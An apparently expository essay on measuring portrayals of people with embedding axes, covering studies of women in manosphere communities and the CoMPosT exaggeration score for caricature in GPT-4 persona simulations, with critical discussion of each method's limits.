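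The students ranked four methods this time, leaving out GloVe because it gives "person" the same embedding in every context. The best version again had the best mean rank, at 2.15, but its 95 per cent interval of 1.75 to 2.56 includes 2.5, the average for a method with no advantage. This is some evidence that the axes can detect differences between contexts, but it is much weaker than the evidence from named occupations.

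Keeping the word fixed is still a sound way to rule out the word's identity as the explanation for a difference. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) does this to test whether a model separates a word's senses. It compares occurrences of a single word form, so the word's identity cannot explain any separation that appears after the embedding layer. Researchers also use "a person" as a neutral speaker when studying how language models imitate personas.

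The replacement removes only one word's associations. If the sentence also contains "hospital" and "patient", BERT's learned associations with those words still affect the score. The remaining difference between contexts therefore depends on how BERT represents them, which can include prejudices from its training.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the associations of "person" by masking the target word and embedding only the 20 tokens around it. They took news sentences about China, Mexico and Canada in two subject areas, politics and culture, and asked 20 people to rank three methods by their top five poles. The masking method had a mean rank of 1.68, compared with 1.93 for BERT vectors on the contextual axes and 2.40 for random poles, though the intervals for the first two overlap.

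The two methods differ more clearly in the poles themselves. Zeng and colleagues measured how much each country's poles for politics overlapped with its poles for culture, dividing the number of shared poles by the number of distinct ones. The average was 0.889 for the BERT vectors and 0.310 for the masked contexts. With five poles per list, an average of 0.889 would result if two countries had identical lists for both subjects and the third country's lists shared four poles. The BERT vectors evidently captured little about the subject. But the comparison used BERT vectors without the "person" replacement, so it doesn't show that masking works better than replacing the word and subtracting a typical score.

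### Women in men's online communities

Lucy and colleagues then applied both approaches to the manosphere, a group of online communities whose mostly male members hold alternative beliefs about relationships and gender. These members include pick-up artists, men's rights activists and incels, who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The data cover November 2005 to December 2019 and contain more than 2.1 billion tokens, about 1.3 billion from 60 Reddit communities and 800 million from seven separate forums. For comparison, Lucy and colleagues collected another 1.2 billion tokens from five mainstream Reddit communities about dating and relationships.

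The study examined how references to women had changed. The change could come from writers choosing more hostile words for women or using the same words in more hostile contexts.

The paper builds a vocabulary of 6,613 terms for people and estimates each term's gender. Some terms, such as "wife", are gendered by definition. For the others, it uses software that links pronouns to nouns, and scores each term by how often it goes with "she" or "he". A score of 1 means only feminine pronouns, and a term counts as feminine if it scores above 0.75. "Accuser" is more feminine in the manosphere than in the mainstream communities.

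This gave 1,482 feminine terms. Lucy and colleagues averaged each term's vectors over a sample of up to 500 occurrences per year from each platform and ideology, and grouped the terms by when they were most popular. Terms that peaked later, around the same time as the incel movement and a separatist movement called Men Going Their Own Way, scored closer to "detestable" and "dirty" than terms that peaked earlier. On the lovable–detestable axis, phrases such as "sweet girl" are at the "lovable" end, and the terms at the "detestable" end are mostly sexual insults.

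Each term has one score for the whole period, so the finding is about which terms became popular and doesn't show that any particular term became more hostile. Many two-word terms also contain an adjective, and "beautiful girl" is likely to score near "lovable" because of "beautiful". The scores are still useful for studying which words people chose, but they don't show what people wrote around those words.

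To measure the contexts alone, Lucy and colleagues kept 287 single-word feminine terms and replaced each with "person" or "people". They left out two-word terms because the first word is often a description and therefore part of the context. For each month, they sampled up to 1,000 occurrences from the manosphere and as many from the mainstream communities.

The manosphere's contexts were closer than mainstream contexts to "detestable", "sickening" and "dirty". The difference was especially large from late 2017 to mid-2019, at the height of the incel movement. Reddit banned its main incel community in November 2017 and restricted access to two others in September 2018, but the negative associations persisted.

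The mainstream comparison matters because relationship posts are often about arguments and break-ups. If these topics alone explained the scores, both groups should score about the same. But the groups may differ in other topics, such as crime or divorce courts, so the comparison removes only part of this problem. The monthly samples also pool all the manosphere communities, so contexts could become more negative on average because hostile communities grew, even if no community became more hostile.

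In a third analysis, Lucy and colleagues compared ordinary words with slang. Some men's communities call women by a shortened form of "female humanoid", and some women's communities use a similar word for men. The researchers replaced all of these words with "people" and trained a classifier to predict the original word from the context's axis scores. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 and 0.78 for two slang words for women and 0.67 for the slang word for men.

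Lucy and colleagues conclude that the slang words appear in more dehumanising contexts than ordinary words. They show three axes, including good–evil, that were important to the classifiers and relevant to this hypothesis. But for one slang word for women, the most important axis was empirical–theoretical, and the third was blond–brunet. The contexts clearly differ, but dehumanisation is only one of the differences. The researchers also chose which axes to show after seeing the results.

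### Association and attribution

Even a reliable difference between contexts can have several meanings. An axis score measures association, or how close the encoder places a mention to the words at one pole. A mention can have this association without attribution, which is a claim about the person, such as a writer calling a woman detestable.

The link between health occupations and "unhealthy" is an association of this kind, and similar ones remain after the replacement with "person". The sentence about using mathematics at work scores close to "calculable", although nobody would call the mathematician calculable. Zeng and colleagues find that trade news associates several countries with "overseas" and that cultural news associates Canada with "north". They acknowledge that these poles reflect the subject or geography rather than a stereotype.

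The ambiguity is more serious for groups that face hostility. Lucy and colleagues ask what it would mean if contexts for women were closer to "unpleasant". The writers might find women unpleasant, or they might be reporting unpleasant things that happen to women, or both. A support group for victims of domestic violence and a forum full of contempt for women could get similar scores for opposite reasons. In the manosphere, "accusers" is among the terms closest to "detestable". The members may well despise women who accuse men, but discussions of accusations in any community are likely to contain words about crime and disgust.

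Film plots show the same problem. Field and Tsvetkov find that their method often gives characters a negative score when they die, including heroes whom the audience mourns. It also gives Belloq, the villain of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, a surprisingly positive score. In the plot summary, he mostly "arrives" and "performs a ceremonial opening". Readers know he is a villain only from the wider story, which a single sentence may not convey.

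### Reading the sentences behind a score

Lucy and colleagues suggest reading the sentences with the most extreme scores, which is possible because every mention has its own score. On the lovable–detestable axis, the highest score among their published examples is 0.244, for a sentence that calls women evil and warns that they will use something against men. At the other end, a sentence with a score of −0.156 describes two little "people" as absolutely amazing. The hostile examples attribute traits to the people they mention, which suggests that at least some of the high scores reflect contempt.

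Extreme sentences are less useful for explaining an average. A few hundred hateful posts could fill the top of the list while the difference between two communities comes mostly from thousands of mildly negative posts about break-ups. A researcher could learn more by drawing random sentences from both communities, hiding their source, and having people judge whether the writer attributes the quality to the woman, describes something that happened to her, or merely discusses a related subject. The researcher could then see whether attributions account for the difference.

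Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that a measurement based on embeddings should be traceable to text in this way. As one test, he proposes showing annotators the words or texts closest to a direction, without telling them what it is supposed to measure, and checking whether they agree on the concept. He also suggests comparing an encoder's similarity for rewordings that preserve meaning with its similarity for strings that look alike but differ in meaning. "The woman insulted the man" and "The man insulted the woman" would be a good example of strings that look alike but differ in meaning. An encoder that barely distinguishes them is a poor choice for measuring attribution.

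Contextual vectors at least sometimes reflect who did what. When Field and Tsvetkov scored the characters in a summary of *The Dark Knight*, Batman got his most positive score and the Joker his most negative from the same sentence, in which Batman apprehends the Joker. A score that depended only on the sentence's topic would have moved both characters in the same direction. This is a single example from ELMo, so it doesn't establish how often encoders represent such roles correctly.

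### Using grammatical relations

Another remedy is to consider only words that have a particular grammatical relation to the person. *Connotation Frames* (2015), by Rashkin, Singh and Choi, describes the sentiment and presupposed facts that a verb implies about the people involved. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), by Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, turns such descriptions into scores. Each verb $V$ has a power value of 1, 0 or −1. The agent $A$, who performs the action, gets this value, and the theme $T$, who undergoes it, gets the opposite:

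$$\text{Power}(A)=V_{\text{power}},\qquad \text{Power}(T)=-V_{\text{power}}$$

A person's score is the average over all the verbs they appear with. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. It gives the example "Jack trapped Alice", in which Jack has more power than Alice. Swapping the names swaps their scores, although the words are the same. The study used Riveter (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023), a software package that measures power, agency and sentiment from verbs.

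On the #MeToo articles, the verb-based method identified the more powerful person in 71.4 per cent of the pairs it could score, compared with 55.1 per cent for the best embedding method on the same pairs. It could score only 49 of the 383 pairs, because both people had to appear with verbs from the lexicon. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy is about 59 to 84 per cent, and probably wider because the same people appear in several pairs. On the *Forbes* ranking, the method had a correlation of −0.12, so it may be too coarse to rank people who are all powerful.

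Lucy and colleagues also say that relying on grammar leads to sparsity, since many mentions of a person have no informative verb or adjective attached. In their sentence about the mathematician, the only verbs connected to "person" are "is" and "uses", and neither suggests mathematics. An axis score draws on the whole sentence, so it can reflect the mathematical topic.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by using grammar to select the words and an axis to score them. Lucy and colleagues cite *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) as an example of using axes to compare words that have a specific relation to people. That study found that GPT-3 described feminine characters as less powerful than masculine ones. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) also selects words by their grammatical relations, but does not use axes.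 In news reports of a shooting, it separately collects the words that modify the gunman, the victims and the event. It also links expressions such as "he" and "suspect" to the gunman, so it finds more relevant words than a search for his name would.

In "Her hateful ex-husband insulted her", a grammar-based approach would assign "hateful" to the ex-husband and "insulted" to the woman, as the person insulted. An axis score for the woman's mention could mix the two. But grammar doesn't show whether a writer is being sarcastic or quoting someone they disagree with. In "He says women are evil", the approach would assign "evil" to women whether the writer agrees with him or condemns him.

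## Scoring a text between a persona and a topic

Researchers sometimes ask a language model to answer a survey or post on a forum as a particular kind of person, and study the results in place of real people's answers. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments as a nonbinary person on how to read guitar music. The examples they publish are mostly about self-expression, acceptance and inclusion, and contain almost nothing about reading music.

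The measure of this tendency replaces the two antonyms of a semantic axis with a persona and a topic. For example, a comment scores high if it resembles what GPT-4 writes as a nonbinary person when the prompt names no topic, and low if it resembles what GPT-4 writes about guitar music when the prompt names no speaker.

Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. They first measure individuation, which is whether the persona changes the text at all. They train a classifier on 80 per cent of the texts to distinguish the persona's comments on a topic from "a person's" comments on it. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining texts, where guessing would give 0.5. A high score alone does not show caricature. Conservatives and liberals disagree about abortion, for example, so a classifier could separate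 their comments even if both were realistic. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure exaggeration, using the axis.

### Three sets of texts

Each axis requires three prompts. For one of the personas and topics in the study, they are:

| Texts | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Target | A nonbinary person posted the following comment on How to Dress For a Funeral to an online forum: |
| Persona-only | A nonbinary person posted the following comment to an online forum: |
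| Topic-only | A person posted the following comment on How to Dress For a Funeral to an online forum: |

GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each prompt. The forum study covers 60 topics and 14 personas besides "person", so it needs 840 axes, one for each combination.

The topic-only texts show what GPT-4 writes by default, which is not the same as a neutral view. Cheng and colleagues point out that English speakers often use "person" as if it meant "man", and that language models tend towards Western, white and masculine perspectives. A persona close to these defaults may therefore look less exaggerated than one further away.

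The persona-only and topic-only prompts should differ as little as possible in format, because any difference between the resulting texts can affect the axis. In the forum version, all three prompts ask for a comment. Cheng and colleagues also tested an interview version. Its target and topic-only prompts contain a question and leave space for an answer, while its persona-only prompt asks for a "comment". In that version, the axis could partly measure the difference between answering a question and introducing oneself.

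In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) used the method on accounts of historical events, with prompts that differ even more. Their topic-only prompt asks the model to describe an event and names no speaker, while their persona-only prompt tells it to speak as, for example, a survivor. The first will probably produce a detached summary and the second a personal statement. An emotional first-person account of the event could then score closer to the persona because of its style. Lamia and colleagues acknowledge that the method may confuse stylistic elaboration with exaggeration.

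### Finding the seed words

Cheng and colleagues take the seed words from the texts themselves. They look for words that are much more common in the persona-only texts than in the topic-only texts, and the reverse, using a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed for political speeches (*Fightin’ Words*, 2008).

Simple comparisons of word frequency work badly. Monroe and colleagues compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate. When they subtracted one party's word frequencies from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" topped the lists, because a small relative difference in the frequency of a very common word is a large absolute difference. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

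Their solution is to divide each word's log-odds ratio by its standard error. Let $y_w^{p}$ and $y_w^{t}$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in the persona-only and topic-only texts, and $n^{p}$ and $n^{t}$ the total number of words in each set. Then

$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y_w^{p}+\alpha_w}{n^{p}+\alpha_0-y_w^{p}-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^{t}+\alpha_w}{n^{t}+\alpha_0-y_w^{t}-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w\approx\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{p}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^{t}+\alpha_w}}}$$

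The prior $\alpha_w$ acts like extra occurrences of the word $w$ added to both sets, in proportion to how common the word is in some larger body of text. The total over all words is $\alpha_0$. The prior pulls the two sets' frequencies towards each other, so it takes more evidence for a word to stand out. It also keeps the ratio finite when a word is missing from one set.

Suppose each set contains 10,000 words and the prior adds 1,000 (all counts are invented):

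| Word | Persona-only | Topic-only | Added by the prior | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 150 | 0 | 5 | 3.45 | 7.6 |
| the | 400 | 440 | 50 | −0.09 | −1.4 |
| umbrella | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

Words with a z-score above 1.96 become seed words for the persona, and words with a z-score below −1.96 become seed words for the topic. Only "gender" qualifies in this example. "The" differs too little between the sets, and "umbrella" is too rare to show a reliable difference. Cheng and colleagues take their prior from other texts with the same persona and topic or with the defaults.

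For the nonbinary persona and the funeral topic, the top seed words include:

| Persona | Topic |
|---|---|
| gender, nonbinary, identity, identities, understanding, my, binary, everyone, society, identify | funeral, family, dress, colors, deceased, wearing, black, the, appropriately, dark |

Most of the words are easy to assign to one side or the other, but "my" and "the" have little to do with either gender or funerals. Monroe and colleagues also mark a cut-off at 1.96 in their graphs, but warn that it is unclear what cut-off separates words that matter from words that don't. The test counts every word as separate evidence, but a hundred answers to one prompt tend to repeat the same phrases, and a comment that mentions "gender" once will often mention it again. The z-scores therefore probably overstate how reliable the differences are.

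Counting also doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings. "Black" is a seed word for the funeral topic because mourners wear black, but with a Black persona, the persona-only texts would use the same word for race. The counts might then cancel out, or "black" might become a seed word for either the persona or the topic while some of the sentences containing it come from the other.

A more basic problem is that the two sets differ in both speaker and subject. Monroe and colleagues compared speeches on a single topic, and considered sorting speeches by topic a crucial first step for their purposes. The persona-only prompt names no topic, so the seed words may reflect whatever topic GPT-4 chose. For a man and the topic "How to Know if You Love Someone", the persona's seed words include "laptop", "performance", "battery" and "purchased". GPT-4 had often written product reviews when asked for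 a man's comment without a topic. For a woman, the seed words include "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction".

The man's axis therefore runs roughly from love to laptop reviews. A comment full of clichés about how men express their feelings could score low because it has nothing to do with laptops. The choice of product may reflect a stereotype, but the axis can detect that stereotype only in texts about such products. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the general limit that the persona pole contains words that distinguish one simulation in one context, and doesn't show everything the model associates with a group.

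### Building the axis

Cheng and colleagues represent each seed word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it, across both the persona-only and the topic-only texts. They average the seed words' vectors at each pole and subtract the topic average from the persona average, as for any other semantic axis. The encoder is Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which produces one vector of 768 numbers for a sentence or short paragraph.

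The result differs from the antonym axes of Lucy and colleagues in several ways:

| | Antonym axes | Persona–topic axes |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | a mention of a word | a whole text |
| Source of seed words | WordNet | a comparison of generated texts |
| Vector of a seed word | the word's own vector in selected Wikipedia sentences | the vector of whole sentences that contain the word |
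| Encoder | BERT-base | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Correction | z-scoring of dimensions | anchored normalisation |
| Where an axis applies | any text | one persona and one topic |

Unlike an antonym axis, a persona–topic axis changes when a researcher switches from GPT-4 to another generator, because each generator supplies its own seed words and sentences. If two generators both score 0.4 for the same persona and topic, their outputs lie equally far along their own axes, but the texts that define those axes may have little in common.

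Using whole sentences also makes the seed words less distinct. In a sentence that contains "gender", "identity" and "society", all three words get the same sentence vector. If two seed words always appear in the same sentences, their average vectors are identical, even if their meanings are unrelated.

This weakens the leave-one-out test, which Cheng and colleagues also ran on their axes. All of their axes passed, whereas many antonym axes failed. But sentences containing the removed word usually contain other seed words from the same pole, so most of the removed word's sentences are still in the rebuilt pole. Removing those sentences too would make the test harder to pass. Cheng and colleagues also inspected the word lists and could easily tell which belonged to the persona and which to the topic. This shows that the two sets of texts are about different things, but the man's list would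 also pass this inspection.

The larger change is that a persona and a topic are not opposites, although the axis treats them as if they were. "Beautiful" tends to exclude "ugly", but a comment explaining how to choose between a suit and a dress for a funeral can be entirely about funeral clothes and entirely about being nonbinary.

### From cosine to exaggeration score

Each target text gets an axis score, its cosine similarity to the axis, and Cheng and colleagues average these over all the texts for a prompt. They then rescale the average with the persona-only and topic-only texts as reference points, or anchors. If $s$ is the average axis score of the target texts, $s_{\text{topic}}$ that of the topic-only texts and $s_{\text{persona}}$ that of the persona-only texts, the exaggeration score is

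$$E=\frac{s-s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}}-s_{\text{topic}}}$$

The topic-only texts score 0 and the persona-only texts score 1. Suppose the topic-only texts average −0.30, the persona-only texts 0.40 and the target texts −0.05. The score is then

$$E=\frac{-0.05-(-0.30)}{0.40-(-0.30)}=\frac{0.25}{0.70}\approx 0.36$$

The target texts' average score lies 36 per cent of the way from the topic-only average to the persona-only average. This doesn't mean that 36 per cent of their content is caricature. The average also doesn't show how the texts vary. It would be almost the same if every text scored −0.05 or if, out of 100 texts, 36 matched the persona-only average and 64 matched the topic-only average. Researchers should also look at the distribution, because a generator that produces an extreme caricature a third of the time poses a different problem from one that always exaggerates a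 little.

Other invented values show how the formula behaves in more awkward cases:

| Case | Topic-only | Persona-only | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Text unrelated to either end | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.43 |
| More persona language than the persona-only texts | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| More topical than the topic-only texts | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.37 | −0.10 |
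| More extreme persona-only texts | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Anchors close together | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Same anchors, slightly higher target | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

A soup recipe whose embedding is at right angles to the axis scores 0.43, higher than the target texts in the first row, although it contains nothing about the persona. The same could happen if the generator refuses to answer or goes off topic. As on any semantic axis, a middling score can mean that a text is similar to both ends or to neither, so the similarity to each end is worth reporting too. Researchers can also score some irrelevant texts for comparison.

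The normalised score can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Cheng and colleagues give for it, because the formula does not enforce those limits. It exceeds 1 if adding the topic to the prompt produces even more persona language than the prompt without a topic. It falls below 0 if the persona makes the text more topical, which could easily happen when the persona is a mechanic and the topic is cars. Cutting these values off at 0 or 1 would discard useful information.

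**Extreme persona-only texts.** In the fifth row, the persona-only texts have moved further from the topic while the target texts have stayed the same, and the score falls from 0.36 to 0.28. A generator with a very stereotyped idea of a persona can thus get a lower exaggeration score than one with a mild idea of it. (In practice the axis would change as well, so the effect could be larger or smaller.)

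The score is more sensitive to small shifts in the target texts when the anchors are close together. If the anchors are only 0.05 apart, a shift of 0.01 changes the score by 0.2, compared with about 0.014 for the wider anchors. Anchors could move close together when a persona's default subject resembles the topic. For example, GPT-4's comments for a man with no topic are often about laptops and phones, and one of the topics is "Computers and Electronics". The seed words for a Hispanic persona include "traditions", "celebrate" and "our", which are also seed words for the topic "Holidays and Traditions" on the woman's axis.

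Sampling error matters more when the anchors are close together. If the cosines of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 100 texts has a standard error of 0.01. With anchors 0.05 apart, that error becomes 0.2 on the exaggeration scale, not counting the uncertainty in the anchors. Researchers should report the distance between the anchors and leave out axes where it is close to zero. To get a realistic margin of error, they can resample all three sets of texts and rebuild the axis each time.

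Cheng and colleagues calculated that 41 texts per set would be enough to distinguish an exaggerated simulation from one with a score of 0, assuming a mean score of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.37. With the same standard deviation, comparing two personas on a single topic would take about 860 texts for each persona to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Averaging over many topics helps, but the distance between the anchors differs from topic to topic, so the average combines scores measured in different units.

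### Persona language that belongs in the answer

Some texts score high even though they answer the question directly. The seed words for a conservative persona include "government", "responsibility", "limited" and "intervention". If the topic is whether to raise the federal minimum wage, a conservative who opposes it may well answer by objecting to government intervention, which moves the comment towards the persona pole.

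Cheng and colleagues define exaggeration as having more of the persona's characteristics and less of the topic's. The axis can't separate these two conditions. Suppose persona content and topic content are perpendicular directions. A persona-only text is then (1, 0), a topic-only text is (0, 1), and the axis is (1, −1). A text with all of its topic content and half as much persona content is (0.5, 1), and its exaggeration score is about 0.28. Doubling the topic content while keeping the persona content the same gives (0.5, 2), which scores about 0.14. The score depends on the ratio of persona to topic content, so a long, informative answer with a personal introduction can score the same as a short answer with the same ratio.

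Just naming the persona can also raise the score, since "nonbinary" and "Hispanic" are seed words. A comment that begins "As a nonbinary person" and then gives ordinary advice about funeral clothes will probably score somewhat higher than the advice alone. Researchers could delete such introductions and score the texts again. If most of the exaggeration disappears, it came mainly from naming the persona, which is less serious than giving a stereotyped answer.

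### How much the seed words add

The anchor texts define 0 and 1 and also supply the sentences for both poles, so the seed words may make little difference. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but the derivation below follows from their formulas if every text embedding has length 1.

The encoder meets this condition. The code in its Sentence Transformers model card averages the vectors of a text's word pieces, then scales the average to length 1. By default, the encoder cuts off texts after 384 word pieces, so the end of a longer text would not affect its score, but most forum comments are short enough to fit.

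Let $V$ be the axis. For an embedding $x$ of length 1, the cosine with $V$ is $x\cdot V/\lVert V\rVert$. The average cosine of a set of texts therefore equals the dot product of their average embedding with $V/\lVert V\rVert$. Let $\bar x$, $\bar p$ and $\bar t$ be the average embeddings of the target, persona-only and topic-only texts. The exaggeration score becomes

$$E=\frac{(\bar x-\bar t)\cdot V}{(\bar p-\bar t)\cdot V}$$

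The length of $V$ cancels. If we project the three averages onto the axis, the score is the target's position between the two anchors, as a fraction of the distance from topic to persona.

Any component that all the texts share also cancels, because each bracket is a difference between two averages. Anchored normalisation therefore removes the constant offset that makes 0 an unreliable midpoint on an uncorrected axis. Unlike z-scoring, it doesn't divide each dimension by its standard deviation, so a dimension with unusually large differences between texts can still dominate the score.

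The simplest axis between the two sets would be the difference between their averages, $D=\bar p-\bar t$, which needs no seed words. To compare it with the actual axis, suppose that the encoder embeds whole comments and that the comments containing a seed word are typical of the set they come from. The persona pole then takes a share $a$ of its weight from the persona-only texts and the rest from the topic-only texts. The topic pole takes a smaller share $b$ from the persona-only texts. This gives

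$$V=\big(a\bar p+(1-a)\bar t\,\big)-\big(b\bar p+(1-b)\bar t\,\big)=(a-b)\,D$$

Under these assumptions, the seed words affect only the length of the axis, which has no effect on the score. Any seed words would therefore produce the same scores, as long as the persona pole's words are more common in the persona-only texts than the other pole's words are. Including a word like "the", which occurs in nearly every text in both sets, would do little harm, because its vector lies roughly halfway between the two averages.

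Seed words do make a difference when the texts containing them are unusual for their set. Suppose 80 of the persona-only texts are about identity, with the vector (1, 0, 0), and 20 are about cooking, with the vector (0, 1, 0). All the topic-only texts are (0, 0, 1). If the seed words come only from the identity texts, the seed-word axis is (1, 0, −1), while the difference between the averages is (0.8, 0.2, −1). The two axes give these scores:

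| Target text | With seed words | With the difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| About identity | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| About cooking | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| About the topic | 0 | 0 |

The seed words separate identity from cooking more clearly by reducing the influence of the cooking texts, which contain little about the persona. The cooking text still scores 0.56 because it is so far from the topic. The seed words could also have a larger effect if the encoder embeds single sentences for the poles, as Cheng and colleagues describe, and whole comments for the anchors. A sentence containing "gender" may well focus more on identity than the comment around it.

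Researchers can measure how much the seed words contribute by calculating every score twice, once with each axis, which requires no new texts. If the results nearly agree, the seed words mainly serve as a readable summary of the two sets. This summary is still useful, because a researcher who sees "laptop" and "battery" in the list can tell immediately that the persona pole is not about what they intended.

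Researchers can also check the axis by building it from half of the anchor texts and calculating the anchor scores from the other half. If the same texts are used for both, the axis fits their accidental differences, and the anchors look further apart than they are. For example, two sets of texts from the same prompt would differ by chance in some words, and an axis built from those words would probably separate the sets. In the half not used to build the axis, the two anchors would have nearly the same average score, and the researcher would know not to use the axis.

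## What persona-topic scores found, and what they support

Following David Perkins's 1975 definition, Cheng and colleagues say caricature requires both exaggeration and individuation, which means the exaggerated features must be ones that set the subject apart. Drawing a politician with an enormous nose is caricature if the politician's nose is already rather large, but if it is small, the drawing is just inaccurate.

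### The individuation test

The classifier that tests for individuation is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It is trained on 160 of the 200 comments on a topic, half of them written for the persona and half for the default, "a person". Its accuracy on the other 40 is the individuation score. If the score is close to 0.5, there is no need to measure exaggeration, because comments that look just like the default can't be caricatures.

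With only 40 test comments, a classifier that guesses at random scores 0.65 or higher about 4 per cent of the time, so a single score near 0.65 is weak evidence. Averages over many topics are more reliable, and the lowest average for any persona was 0.65, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The broad pattern stayed the same with another encoder and with a method that splits the comments into two clusters without using information about which prompt produced them.

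The score depends on how varied the comments are, as well as on how much the persona changes them. Suppose the persona moves the average comment by one unit. If the comments in each set have a standard deviation of one unit, the best cut-off sorts 69 per cent of them correctly. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a unit, it sorts 98 per cent correctly. When GPT-4 answered survey questions instead of writing forum comments, every persona's score averaged above 0.95. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to less varied answers and conclude that the score isn't useful for comparing personas in that setting.

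A trivial difference can also produce a high score. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) adapts both the individuation and the exaggeration score, but removes declarations such as "As a politically conservative individual" before running the classifier, because they would reveal the persona. Cheng and colleagues do not describe doing this, and many of the comments they publish for nonbinary personas begin with such a declaration.

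Both scores compare GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, which departs from Perkins's definition. If GPT-4 made every simulated 40-year-old talk about beekeeping, whatever the topic, a classifier would easily identify their comments, and the comments would score high for exaggeration. This would be a distortion rather than a caricature, but distinguishing the two requires information about real 40-year-olds, which neither score uses.

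### GPT-4's scores in 2023

The forum experiment used five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political ideologies, three ages (20, 40 and 80) and the neutral "person". The 60 topics formed 30 pairs, each with a general and a specific version. Half the pairs came from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and half from ProCon.org, which lists controversial questions. One pair was "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". GPT-4 wrote about 90,000 comments.

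In the interview experiment, the prompt contained a description of the speaker followed by a question from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Cheng and colleagues randomly chose 30 questions from a set that earlier researchers had labelled the most contentious, and removed the answer options so that GPT-4 had to reply in its own words.

Since almost every persona passed the individuation test, Cheng and colleagues compared personas and topics using only the exaggeration score. In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. The top five in the interview setting were the same, except that the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. Men and women had the lowest scores. The pattern mostly agrees with earlier findings that language technology best reflects the views of liberal, white and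 younger people, though the fairly low scores for the Asian persona and for women surprised Cheng and colleagues.

General topics scored higher than specific ones, and the WikiHow topics scored higher than the controversial ones. The top five were "Health", "Philosophy and Religion", "Education and Communications", "Relationships" and "Finance and Business". Cheng and colleagues also compared health topics at five levels of specificity, and the scores fell as the topics became more specific. The broadest topic was "health". The most specific were questions from the Reddit community AskReddit, such as one asking what had helped people's mental health most in a very dark period. The researchers wrote the topics for the levels in between.

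They chose health because it had the highest score, so related topics would probably have scored lower even if specificity made no difference. A decline across several levels is harder to explain this way. A specific prompt may also lower the score by adding topical content without removing any persona content, since the score depends on the ratio between the two. Their advice to simulate specific topics is still sensible, but the lower scores don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 used fewer clichés.

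The interview scores were about as high as those for specific forum topics. To test whether the prompt format was responsible, Cheng and colleagues put the survey questions into the forum prompt and the forum topics into the interview prompt. The differences between topics remained, although the scores were slightly higher overall than with the original combinations.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 completed Twitter posts by Republicans and Democrats about 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labour unions and feminists. The Republican posts scored higher on average, and posts about groups generally scored higher than posts about individuals. Among the public figures, Anthony Fauci had the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues describe him as the only non-politician, but the list also includes Clarence Thomas, a Supreme Court justice. In any case, one low score is weak evidence about politicians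 in general.

### Later models

In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) repeated the forum experiment to check a software framework for simulating groups of language-model agents. They used the same 15 personas and 30 topic pairs, but generated the responses with GPT-3.5-turbo. Their scores differed from the originals by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.23 when they shuffled the responses at random.

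This is weaker support than it appears, because Kuroki and colleagues sorted both sets of scores before comparing them. If the original scores are 0.6 for a nonbinary person and 0.1 for a man, and the reproduction gives 0.1 and 0.6, the sorted sets are identical and the error is 0, even though the two personas have swapped scores. The result shows that the framework produces a similar range of scores, but not that it reproduces which personas score highest. Kuroki and colleagues ran formal equivalence tests on three other tasks, but not on this one. The published results came from GPT-4, and they don't explain how they obtained original scores for GPT-3.5-turbo.

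Nobody seems to have published exaggeration scores on these forum or interview prompts for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The ranking of personas therefore describes GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and may well be different for newer models.

Other measures suggest that newer models still exaggerate at least some personas. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from real people's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large US survey. They then had language models answer a questionnaire about the two parties as those people, including a "feeling thermometer" that rates each party from 0 to 100. With full personas, the gap between the models' ratings of the persona's own party and the other party was about 15 points larger than the gap in the real people's ratings.

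Each full persona stated the person's party and vote, and listed what they love (thermometer ratings of 90 or more) and hate (10 or less). When Michailidis and colleagues removed the lists, the gap shrank to the survey's value, and when they also removed the party, it fell below that value. The lists were accurate, so the models exaggerated correct information from the prompt. For personality traits, removing the lists made almost no difference. Every Democratic agent still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean until the party was removed too.

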